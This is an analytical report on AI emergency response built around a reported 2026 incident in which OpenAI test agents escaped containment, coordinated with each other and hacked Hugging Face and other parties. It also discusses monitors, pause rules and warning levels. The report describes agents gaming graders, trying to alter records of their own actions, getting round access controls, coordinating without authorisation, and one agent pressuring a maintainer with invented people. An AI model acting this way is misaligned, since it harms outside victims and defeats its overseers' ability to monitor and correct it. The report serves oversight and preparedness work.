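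OpenAI is writing clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These repairs suggest that the old plan hadn't firmly settled those questions. The sighting in May and the alert in June were much like the first American Covid case in January 2020, in that the warning arrived in time but nobody was required to act on it.

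Some security engineers think all this makes the incident sound more exotic than it was. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a major failure of ordinary security operations. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared component with network access. It also did not assume that something would eventually break out, although web browser designers have long done so. On this view, OpenAI needed better containment and monitoring more than a new kind of plan.

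Horatau is right that proper isolation might have prevented the emergency. The objection is weaker when applied to the decision of 27 June. A security team that finds unknown code spreading through its network will normally shut it down. Here the code belonged to a hacking test, so staff may have mistaken signs of hacking for a normal part of the test. They needed a rule for telling whether a model was attacking its assigned target or the company, and general security practice does not supply one.

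OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and later as a case of misalignment, in which models resort to methods that their developers did not want.

### AI tools that refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face had a different problem. It had caught the intrusion partly with a language model that picks out signs of real threats from routine security data. It then wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the attacker had done.

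Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which they could use only through the providers' services. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect.

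Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the disclosure attracted even more attention than the attack itself. Filters that block attack commands also stop many people who want to carry out attacks, and Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against the filters. It advised choosing a capable model that you can run yourself and vetting it before an incident. The stolen credentials in the log can then stay on your own systems.

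OpenAI's remedy was to bring Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives defenders use of its models for security work. For a small company without the hardware to run a large model, that may be the only realistic choice. But the company has to arrange access before it needs it, and it would be sending evidence about an unknown attacker to an AI developer. In July, the attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own agents. A sensible plan would include both trusted access and a model run on the company's own hardware, and would set aside an afternoon to test whether the tools refuse to read an old attack log.

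ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more than access and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them.

Hugging Face also changed its own response, so that a severe alert now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because the attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI's server outage, on Independence Day, and its decisive alert also fell on weekends.

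### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing plan rather than writing a new one. By its August report, some parts were in use and others were still being developed.

- Triggers depend on severity. The behaviours that call for escalation include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls. Each level of severity has its own response.
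- Decision rights cover who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, tell affected outsiders, and approve a restart.
- Monitors that read a model's written reasoning now send alerts to security and research staff, with the aim of doing so within 30 minutes after suspicious activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
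- OpenAI is building tools that halt every test of a given type across the company, and a system that ends a test automatically if the paged staff do not answer. Its eventual aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable of these, because when people are unsure, someone now has to make a case for continuing the test, whereas in June someone had to make a case for stopping it. The agents were doing what the tool's alert of 27 June suggested, so under the new rule staff would have been expected to pause the test.

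The rule would have helped on 19 July too. If responders had paused the tests by 12:33, half an hour after the alert, the agents would not have read the 956 secrets (14:43), taken over the underlying machine (15:59) or created the new administrator account (16:48). This assumes the alert counted as severe. It came from an ordinary security tool, not a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, so a plan should set the same deadline for both kinds of alert. Staff would also have needed to know which tests to pause. OpenAI's tools for halting a whole class of tests should make that easier.

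Automatic termination would have made less difference in July, because it acts only when nobody answers an alert. People responded to every alert that went off, but they misjudged the situation or took too long. Automatic termination may matter more in a faster emergency. On 11 July, agents first managed to steal information from Hugging Face's servers, and 26 minutes later they posted working Hugging Face credentials for other agents to use. Half an hour for a notification and another half hour for a decision could be too long against agents that quick.

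OpenAI also paused much more than the original test. It suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If this is true, the most serious delay in the table has a remedy.

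There was enough time for a monitor to catch the agents early. They were back on the internet by 8 July and had a working message board that afternoon, three days before they first ran code at Hugging Face. They were also very open about what they were doing. In the reasoning that OpenAI has published, one agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Even a fairly simple monitor could have caught that.

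But OpenAI was testing the monitor on an incident it already knew about, and during the investigation it improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It also published no false alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that catches the July incident may miss a different one, or may page people so often that they stop taking it seriously.

The old monitors failed because they did not run on these tests, although OpenAI used them on much of its internal coding work. OpenAI appears to have closed this gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

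Future agents may also be less candid. METR found that agents had extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check those records for cheating. They had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true only if METR's transcripts came from a different record than the one the monitors read. In any case, when agents falsify records of their actions, there is reason to doubt a safeguard that depends on reading their reasoning.

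The claim seems believable but limited. Had the current system been in place, it would probably have alerted someone by 10 July. That person might still not have stopped the test, since the staff who received the June alert did not.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

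On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and that some of them acted as coordinators. If so, stopping a single misbehaving agent would have achieved little, because hundreds of others shared its discoveries. The responders were right to act against the message board as well as the tests, and on 20 July they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

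The investigation had substantial limits, which METR discloses. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's response and planned repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and the investigators did not see its technical report before publication. They relied heavily on AI agents to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable.

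The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting anyone in. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. To its credit, OpenAI asked the researchers back twice, the second time to give them fuller data after they had pointed out gaps. According to Fortune (2026), their published analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37.

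As a result, outsiders have examined what the agents did much more closely than what the people did. Advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but they were working for OpenAI. An independent inquiry like those after September 11 or the Gulf oil spill would have first asked why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June and who decided to restart on 7 July.

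The early public accounts also needed correcting. OpenAI first called the more powerful model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never meant to release it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face revised its account of how long the attack had lasted and what data it involved. Such revisions are normal and no sign of bad faith, but anyone who acts on a first statement in an AI emergency should expect parts of it to be wrong.

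### Other escapes, and what counts as worth reporting

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta that its models had hacked one, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). After an enquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

A startup called Irregular ran the tests at Meta and Google. Its spokesperson said that the Meta episode involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week before. When several developers use the same contractor, one of them may still have a problem that another has already found. A plan should therefore specify whom to warn besides the victim.

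The number of outside parties OpenAI notified kept growing and had reached dozens by late September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases, agents had got round access controls. Others involved what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that the owners then have to clean up.

One of these cases shows that the trouble with categories continued after July. OpenAI did not announce that its agents had taken over a German wiki. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had regarded the episode as a kind of misalignment it had already described publicly, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a security incident. Fortune (2026) noted that no US law required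 OpenAI to disclose the episode, although the EU's AI Act may have.

OpenAI has a point about the missing standard, but the owner of a hijacked website needs to be told regardless of how the developer classifies the incident. Governments want to be told too. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. It reached no personal information, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to tell anyone.

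## Which AI emergencies should be planned for, and in how much detail?

OpenAI had a response plan in July 2026, but its agents' break-in at Hugging Face fell between the usual categories of safety and security incident. Planners can try to prevent such surprises by imagining more emergencies and writing a detailed plan for each, or they can write an all-hazards plan based on the functions that most emergencies require. Few organisations have enough staff to do both thoroughly, because they have to rehearse and update every plan as well as write it.

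### What detail is good for

Working through one scenario in detail reveals practical problems that are easy to miss in a list of functions such as "communication". In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, a developer lets a new model do much of its AI research, and the research speeds up tenfold. Some employees think this endangers national security, but they don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency.

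Detail also helps planners estimate how much they need of a resource, such as masks in a pandemic. A review by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) called for "detailed planning assumptions and planning magnitudes" for catastrophes, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *DHS Releases Review of Nationwide Catastrophic Event Preparedness*. For AI, a planner might need to know how many machines a cloud operator can isolate in an hour, or how many customers a developer can warn in a night. Both are hard to estimate without a particular emergency in mind.

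### What carries over from one emergency to another

A detailed plan depends on the planners having guessed the emergency correctly, and Britain guessed wrong when it prepared for influenza. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that such guesses are especially unreliable for AI, because experts disagree enormously about how fast it will progress and new abilities can appear abruptly. Ranking the risks by likelihood does not help much. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years, and many AI emergencies could fall outside those limits.

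Much emergency work is the same whatever the cause. The hijacking protocol was useless on 11 September 2001, but the responders at the Pentagon faced five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. An expert gave this breakdown in *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress. Department of Homeland Security officials had studied 15 very different disasters and estimated that about 80 per cent of the tasks would be necessary in any of them.

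Capability-based planning builds on this overlap. Planners take a varied set of scenarios, list the abilities responders would need in each, and invest in those that recur. The scenarios don't have to come true, because they are used only to find out what a government lacks. For instance, planners could suppose that an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud machines tonight, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the machines down.

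But the 80 per cent figure counts tasks, and the other 20 per cent may include the ones that end the emergency. A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests this could be true of AI. They rated government capabilities against scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and cutting off a deployed AI system in 32 per cent.

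These numbers are very rough, because the team did the rating itself, covered only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. The pattern still makes sense. A good list of telephone numbers helps in every emergency but does not stop an agent, so a broad plan also needs a way to contain one.

### A common core with annexes

The usual compromise is a plan with a common core and a short annex for each kind of emergency that needs special arrangements. The US federal criteria that GAO lists for a good response plan support this approach. They include meeting the needs of the scenarios planners anticipate and being flexible enough for all hazards. Chatham House recommends a similar arrangement for international bodies, which could keep modular crisis tools and add AI-specific updates.

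For an AI emergency, the core would name the person in charge and the deputies, keep the contact list, and set out how to isolate machines, preserve evidence and inform the public. An annex would contain only what differs:

- If somebody has stolen a model's weights, the annex would cover tracing copies and warning likely targets.
- If a user has had a model's help with a biological weapon, health authorities and the police would lead, and the developer's main job would be to hand over its records quickly.
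- If agents have escaped from a test, staff would stop every test that shares a server with it, and warn other companies that use the same contractor.

Each of these annexes could fit on a page or two. The biological annex could draw on plans that health authorities already have. Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could improvise part of the response to biological and cyber emergencies, but much less of the response to loss of control. If they are right, the loss-of-control annex needs the most work.

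There could easily be too many annexes. Gruetzemacher avoids this by grouping loss-of-control events according to the response they need. When systems interact too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers can stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading. An AI that deliberately works against its operators will adapt, so people need a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. If regaining control would be impossible, Gruetzemacher sees no point in a response plan and would instead work beforehand to make infrastructure difficult for an AI to take over.

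This scheme needs few annexes, because each one can cover many scenarios. But it requires responders to tell accident from intent in the first hours. In July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had caused the trouble and still treated it mainly as an ordinary security problem. Each annex should therefore begin with steps that are safe in either case, such as revoking passwords.

### The fifteen National Planning Scenarios

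After 2001, the US government tried to choose a set of disasters for the whole country to plan for. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the Department of Homeland Security used to work out what police, firefighters, hospitals and others should be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, ranging from a nuclear bomb to the contamination of food. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

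DHS listed more than 1,600 distinct tasks that the scenarios would require. It identified about 300 of them as critical and grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. The scenarios were very detailed. *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* (Mayer and Carafano, 2007) describes their timelines, geography and secondary hazards, and a database of invented terrorists with photographs and driving-licence numbers.

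State and local officials complained that nobody had ranked the scenarios by risk and questioned whether so many should be about terrorism. DHS replied that the scenarios were not predictions and only had to cover the full range of capabilities the country might need. GAO's count gives this defence some support, since 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of disaster. Five of the six that applied only to terrorism concerned prevention, so the emphasis on terrorism did not distort the response capabilities very much.

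The list is harder to defend as a guide to spending. Because the scenarios were unranked, GAO could not see how DHS would decide which gaps to fill first. Most of the grant money went towards terrorism, partly because of the scenarios and partly because Congress and the president had told DHS to give terrorism special emphasis. Local officials looked for equipment that would also be useful in the emergencies they actually had.

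The Council left out floods and industrial accidents, either because it thought the country could already handle them or because a listed scenario required the same abilities. Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon blowout showed that neither industry nor government could handle that kind of industrial accident.

Even listed scenarios could be neglected. By 2007, agencies had given priority to pandemics and hurricanes, which the White House had stressed, and Mayer and Carafano saw little sign of comparable effort on the rest. They wanted agencies to use the scenarios more and to base every exercise on them so that lessons could be compared. Mayer had been a DHS official, so he had reason to favour the department's scheme, but the point about comparison is fair. Mengesha and colleagues object instead that the scenarios stayed fixed long after the threats had changed.

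In 2011, a presidential directive confirmed the move to all-hazards planning based on capabilities. Government Technology (2011) called this a reasonable way to stop concentrating on the last disaster, but warned that "the devil is in the details". The difficult part was measurement. GAO found that FEMA, the disaster agency, had no framework for comparing the country's capabilities with those it required. Without one, officials can list many capabilities without ever learning which of them exist.

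### Where the AI scenarios come from

Published AI scenarios come from different methods, and each method makes some emergencies easier to see than others. Wasil and colleagues simply chose three scenarios, which they call "merely illustrative". For each, they named a threat to national security, wrote a plausible story about it, asked how the US government would detect and respond to it, and noted the gaps. Mengesha and colleagues criticise this study, along with others, for examining one class of threat in depth and ignoring the rest. That criticism is unfair to this study, which covers an escape, a theft and a biological weapon. But the study does leave out the failure, without any attack or escape, of an ordinary AI system that many hospitals or banks depend on.

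Stix and colleagues relied less on their own choice of scenarios, because they collected them from other people's work. They kept a passage only if it explained in detail how an outcome came about and met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. They then dropped every scenario whose economic cost they could not estimate. Of the 12 that remained, four end in human extinction, two in pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

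The last filter shaped the set a good deal. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, so the extinction scenarios, a third of the set, may be there partly for that reason. They excluded gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly hand over control, because it was too uncertain. They also gave no likelihoods. The set is therefore a good guide to what people had written about by 2025, but not to which scenarios are most probable. Apollo advises limiting where organisations use an AI system, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. These limits would help in most of the 12 scenarios, and Apollo did not write a separate plan for each.

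RAND's report addresses a single hazard, loss of control, but groups the problems by function, much as an all-hazards plan would. Somani and colleagues use three functions (detection, escalation and containment), which makes it easy to see which one is weak. Their definition of loss of control covers only unintended consequences, so the report is less useful for theft or deliberate misuse, where an AI system may do exactly what its user wants.

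Engineers who study aircraft and nuclear plants often start by asking how each control could fail, rather than by imagining a disaster. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, did this for an imaginary AI developer whose staff use a coding agent. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents and applied three methods of hazard analysis. One looks for roles missing from the published safety rules. Another traces how a command could be wrong, absent or late. The third examines how normal work can gradually weaken safeguards. A related paper, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the same family of methods to look for the causes of loss of control.

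Carlucci and colleagues identified a hazard in which the order to stop an agent comes too late because the warning is stuck in a queue or the company's procedure is slow. OpenAI's delay of more than five hours on 19 July closely fits this description. Another hazard they identified develops over months, as staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and have more code to review with no more reviewers. Every safeguard weakens at once, although none has failed. A scenario writer would probably miss this hazard because it has no single dramatic event.

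Hazard analysis has limits too. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed hazards only within the developer's organization, so their model mostly leaves out harm to the rest of society. Their method for studying gradual erosion assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which doesn't fit agents that tamper with records. They also declined to rank the hazards, because ranking would require data that only developers have. That was honest, but it means planners have a long list of hazards without knowing which to address first.

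Mengesha and colleagues try to choose scenarios more systematically. For each class of threat, they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intends the harm or whether the AI acts without human approval, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. Where several fit, they take the most severe. This should turn up cases nobody would have thought of unprompted. They admit that their choice of classes and questions still limits what they can find, and that another team would have drawn different boundaries.

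The July break-in helps test how closely a scenario has to match the real emergency. In the loss-of-control story by Wasil and colleagues, the developer's safety staff fear that their model will soon be able to hack its way out of a secure research space. OpenAI's agents did get out, but they were taking a hacking test and mainly trying to cheat on it, whereas the model in the story wins over employees with its insights and political skill. A company that had planned for the story would probably have prepared some of the right responses but watched for the wrong warning signs.

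### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when breadth is the better investment. All the numbers are invented. Suppose planners have listed three scenarios, and every emergency, listed or not, would cause the same loss. They can afford one of two options:

- Three detailed plans, each of which cuts the loss by 60 per cent in its own scenario and does nothing elsewhere.
- A common core that cuts the loss by 30 per cent in any emergency, plus one detailed plan that raises the cut to 60 per cent in the likeliest scenario.

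The most likely of the three listed scenarios accounts for half of their combined probability. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the emergency is not on the list, the options compare as follows.

| Emergency | Chance | Cut with three detailed plans | Cut with core and one detailed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest listed scenario | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Either of the other two listed scenarios | 30% | 60% | 30% |
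| Unlisted emergency | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Expected cut | | 36% | 39% |

The mix is slightly better. If the chance of an unlisted emergency is only 10 per cent, the three detailed plans are better, cutting the expected loss by 54 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for the mix. In general, if *u* is the chance of an unlisted emergency, the detailed plans cut the expected loss by 60 × (1 − *u*) per cent and the mix cuts it by 30 + 15 × (1 − *u*) per cent. The two are equal when *u* is one third, and the mix is better when *u* is higher.

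Nobody knows the value of *u* for AI, but planners only have to judge whether it is above or below a third. Three of the five failed plans for earlier disasters prepared for the wrong emergency, though inquiries seldom study plans that work. With so little experience of AI emergencies, a value above a third seems reasonable. The value of *u* also depends on how broadly planners word their scenarios. For example, the events of July 2026 would have fallen under "agents attack another company" but not under "a model escapes while automating research".

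The result also depends on the assumption that detailed plans are useless outside their own scenarios. Real plans share functions, and a contact list written for a theft of weights would also help after an escape. At a 40 per cent chance of an unlisted emergency, the three detailed plans do as well as the mix if they cut the loss from unlisted emergencies by only 7.5 per cent. They also do slightly better than the mix if the core cuts losses by 25 per cent instead of 30. A three-point margin is therefore too small to justify abandoning detailed planning.

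Differences in how much loss each emergency would cause can matter more than any of these factors. If the 40 per cent chance stays the same, but one of the two less likely listed scenarios, with a probability of 15 per cent, would cause ten times the loss of any other emergency, the three detailed plans cut the expected loss by about 50 per cent and the mix cuts it by only 34 per cent. But if the planners move the mix's one detailed plan from the likeliest scenario to the most harmful one, the mix cuts the expected loss by 49 per cent. A detailed plan is best written for the scenario where it would prevent the most harm, which may not be the likeliest.

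The worst scenario imaginable is not necessarily the best one to plan for. Before Hurricane Katrina, the Homeland Security Council ran cabinet-level exercises on extreme combinations of disasters. According to Mayer and Carafano, these showed that the US could not cope with two nuclear explosions followed by a huge hurricane on one coast and a huge earthquake on the other. The lessons were either obvious or too expensive for any president to act on. A small improvement in a terrible case can still be valuable, since cutting a loss of 10 by 5 per cent saves 0.5, while cutting a loss of 1 by 30 per cent saves only 0.3. But planners need some reason to believe that their plan would achieve the 5 per cent reduction.

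The example also assumes that a modest core brings a modest benefit, which may be wrong for loss of control. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues rated, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked even one of those 12 might achieve almost nothing. For example, if it can find the rented machines but has no power to switch them off, the agent keeps running. A planner should therefore follow at least one severe scenario to the end, checking that the core has no such gap, before working on a fourth or fifth annex.

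## How should a plan decide that an emergency has begun?

Even a good plan has no effect until somebody starts it. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had correctly traced suspicious activity to their own agents, but apparently had no clear rule that such a finding should trigger an order to stop. But if a plan starts too easily, people learn to ignore it.

### Indicators, thresholds and declarations

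An indicator is something to watch for, such as an agent's traffic on a network it should not be able to reach. A threshold is the level of that indicator at which someone must respond, such as one connection or a hundred. A declaration is an authorized person's decision that an emergency exists and the plan now applies.

Planners can easily set thresholds for an emergency and forget to say who declares that one has been reached. The American pandemic playbook of 2016 listed warning signs and threat levels, but by 2020 nobody seems to have had the job of announcing that the country had reached one of those levels. AI developers may have a similar gap. OpenAI's response plans included "escalation thresholds and mechanisms" in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But when Carlucci and colleagues reviewed developers'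 published safety rules, they found no named person or team with the authority to pause a model or the job of reporting incidents. They found a named role that could expand a model's use inside the company, but none that could restrict it. They acknowledge that companies may have filled these roles without saying so.

A threshold can also be based on what a model is able to do, so that it can be crossed before the model has done anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Such thresholds give people time to prepare, but a plan also needs thresholds based on events, since a model may do damage before anyone has measured its abilities correctly.

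### When is an alarm strong enough to act on?

An action is worth taking when the probability of a real emergency is greater than the action's cost divided by the loss it would avert. If a step costs a thousandth of the loss it would avert, it is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that on any given night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a developer's agents have escaped. An alarm catches 90 per cent of real escapes and sounds falsely on 1 per cent of ordinary nights. Tonight it sounds. An escape may seem almost certain, but ordinary nights are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real ones. Over 100,000 nights:

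- Agents escape on 100 nights, and the alarm sounds on 90 of them.
- Nothing is wrong on 99,900 nights, and the alarm sounds on 999 of them.

The alarm sounds on 1,089 nights, and there is a real escape on 90 of them, so an alarm tonight has about an 8.3 per cent chance of being real. Whether that is high enough to justify acting depends on which step the developer would take. The figures below are invented, and each step's saving is in addition to what the milder steps would achieve.

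| Step | Cost | Extra loss averted if the emergency is real | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the suspected agents for the night | $20,000 | $10 million | 0.2% |
| Withdraw the model from all customers for a day | $30 million | $200 million | 15% |
| Switch off every data centre that runs the model for a week | $600 million | $1 billion | 60% |

Before the alarm, the chance that agents were loose was 0.1 per cent, too low for even the pause to be worth its cost. After the alarm, the chance is 1 in 12, and the pause costs $20,000 but saves about $830,000 on average. The other two steps still cost more than they would save. If the planners had prepared only the data-centre shutdown, they would do nothing under the rule, despite the 1 in 12 chance.

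The pause also gives engineers time to investigate. Suppose an engineer checks the agents' connections, and would find trouble in 80 per cent of real escapes and 10 per cent of false alarms. If she finds trouble, the probability of a real escape rises to about 42 per cent, which justifies withdrawing the model but not switching off the data centres. If she finds nothing, it falls to about 2 per cent. That is still ten times the level that justifies a pause, so the agents should stay paused until someone has investigated further.

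Nobody knows how likely an AI emergency is before an alarm sounds, but this matters less if the plan has several tiers of response. If the starting chance is 1 in 10,000, the alarm raises it to only 0.9 per cent. If it is 1 in 100, the alarm raises it to 48 per cent. Pausing the model is right in both cases, while withdrawing it is right only in the second. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on pausing, the less disruptive step.

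The rule is harder to use when the possible loss is enormous. If switching off the data centres would avert a loss of $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold drops to 6 per cent and a single alarm is enough. If it might prevent human extinction, almost any rumour would justify it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That is a good argument for spending money on preparation but a weaker one for shutting things down. A plan that required a shutdown at every small chance of disaster would trigger constantly, and its owners would soon disconnect the alarm. Planners weighing a drastic step should therefore also count the trust they would lose if the alarm were false.

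### Automatic triggers, judgement and defaults

Stock exchanges use automatic triggers. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, stops again at 13 per cent, and ends for the day at 20 per cent. The 7 per cent halt was triggered on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. China tried a similar scheme in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. These were so close together that investors rushed to sell after the first halt, before the second could stop them. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

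Automatic triggers are fast, and persuasion can't stop them. But anyone who knows the threshold can respond to it, as the Chinese investors did. A capable AI agent that knew of a limit on its network traffic might stay just below it.

A person can take account of things the planners did not foresee. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. When the response is as drastic as nuclear war, it is clearly worth waiting for a person's judgment. But in less dramatic cases, people tend to wait for proof, and by then a small step may no longer be enough.

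A compromise is to make the planned step the default, so that it goes ahead unless a named person objects in time. OpenAI's new rule, under which staff are expected to pause work if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, is similar. The advantage is that the step still happens when people are unsure or cannot be reached. The danger is that objecting becomes a habit, so anyone who cancels a pause should have to write down why, and someone else should review how often pauses are cancelled.

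These methods suit different tiers. A machine can reasonably pause a few agents by itself, since a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A default works for steps that would annoy many customers but do no lasting harm. The most drastic steps need a person's decision, and a deputy who can make it at any hour. Some emergencies may move faster than people can respond, which is a reason to make more steps reversible so that machines can safely take them.

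### Warning levels for epidemics and terrorism

Tiers don't help if they measure the wrong thing. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had six pandemic phases, which tracked how widely a new influenza virus was spreading but not how ill it made people. WHO moved to phase 6, the highest, on 11 June because the H1N1 "swine flu" virus was spreading through communities in more than one region of the world, although most patients were recovering without treatment. Some European governments had contracts that committed them to buy vaccine at phase 6, and critics accused WHO of causing an expensive overreaction. In 2011 a review committee found no wrongdoing but called for simpler phases and a measure of severity. In 2013 WHO advised countries to act on their own risk assessments rather than on the global phase.

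WHO's formal legal alarm had the opposite defect, because it had only one level. The director-general could declare a "public health emergency of international concern" or not. When the experts advising on that decision met about Covid on 22 and 23 January 2020, they were divided, and some objected that the choice was too crude. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January. Governments have since added a second level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. But it is above the old declaration, so it does not provide the milder, earlier alert that those experts had wanted.

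An earlier alert might not have achieved much. Many governments did little after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. They took serious measures only in March, around the time WHO began calling Covid a pandemic, a word that had no legal force. WHO's recommendations were not binding, and few countries had decided in advance how they would respond to a declaration.

The US government made a similar mistake with terrorism. In March 2002 it introduced five colour-coded threat levels, from green to red. It never used green or blue, the lowest two, and the national level moved back and forth between yellow and orange. It used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after British police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the scheme ended in 2011. People could learn almost nothing from the colours about what to do, and officials had little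 reason to lower the level, since they would take the blame if an attack followed.

The replacement system fixed some of these problems. Its alerts describe the threat, advise people what to do and carry an expiry date. However, an alert required a specific and credible threat, and the Department of Homeland Security issued none in more than four years. In December 2015, the department added a lower level for general warnings, called a "bulletin". An AI plan could also give its alerts an expiry date, so that officials have to justify extending an alert and don't have to take the risk of ending it themselves.

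### Warning levels for AI

The most developed warning scheme for AI follows a method that intelligence services used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, from indications, which are documented cases of them. They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that differ from those of the operators
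- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training and proves to be the wrong one elsewhere
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The scheme then sets levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed.

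The scheme had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2, though its own criteria could support a higher rating. The Level 3 criteria include two or more indicators in the same system, and IST found two in the attack on Hugging Face. The Level 4 criteria include three or more in a single case. IST found three in a British test, where an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to put pressure on its maintainer.

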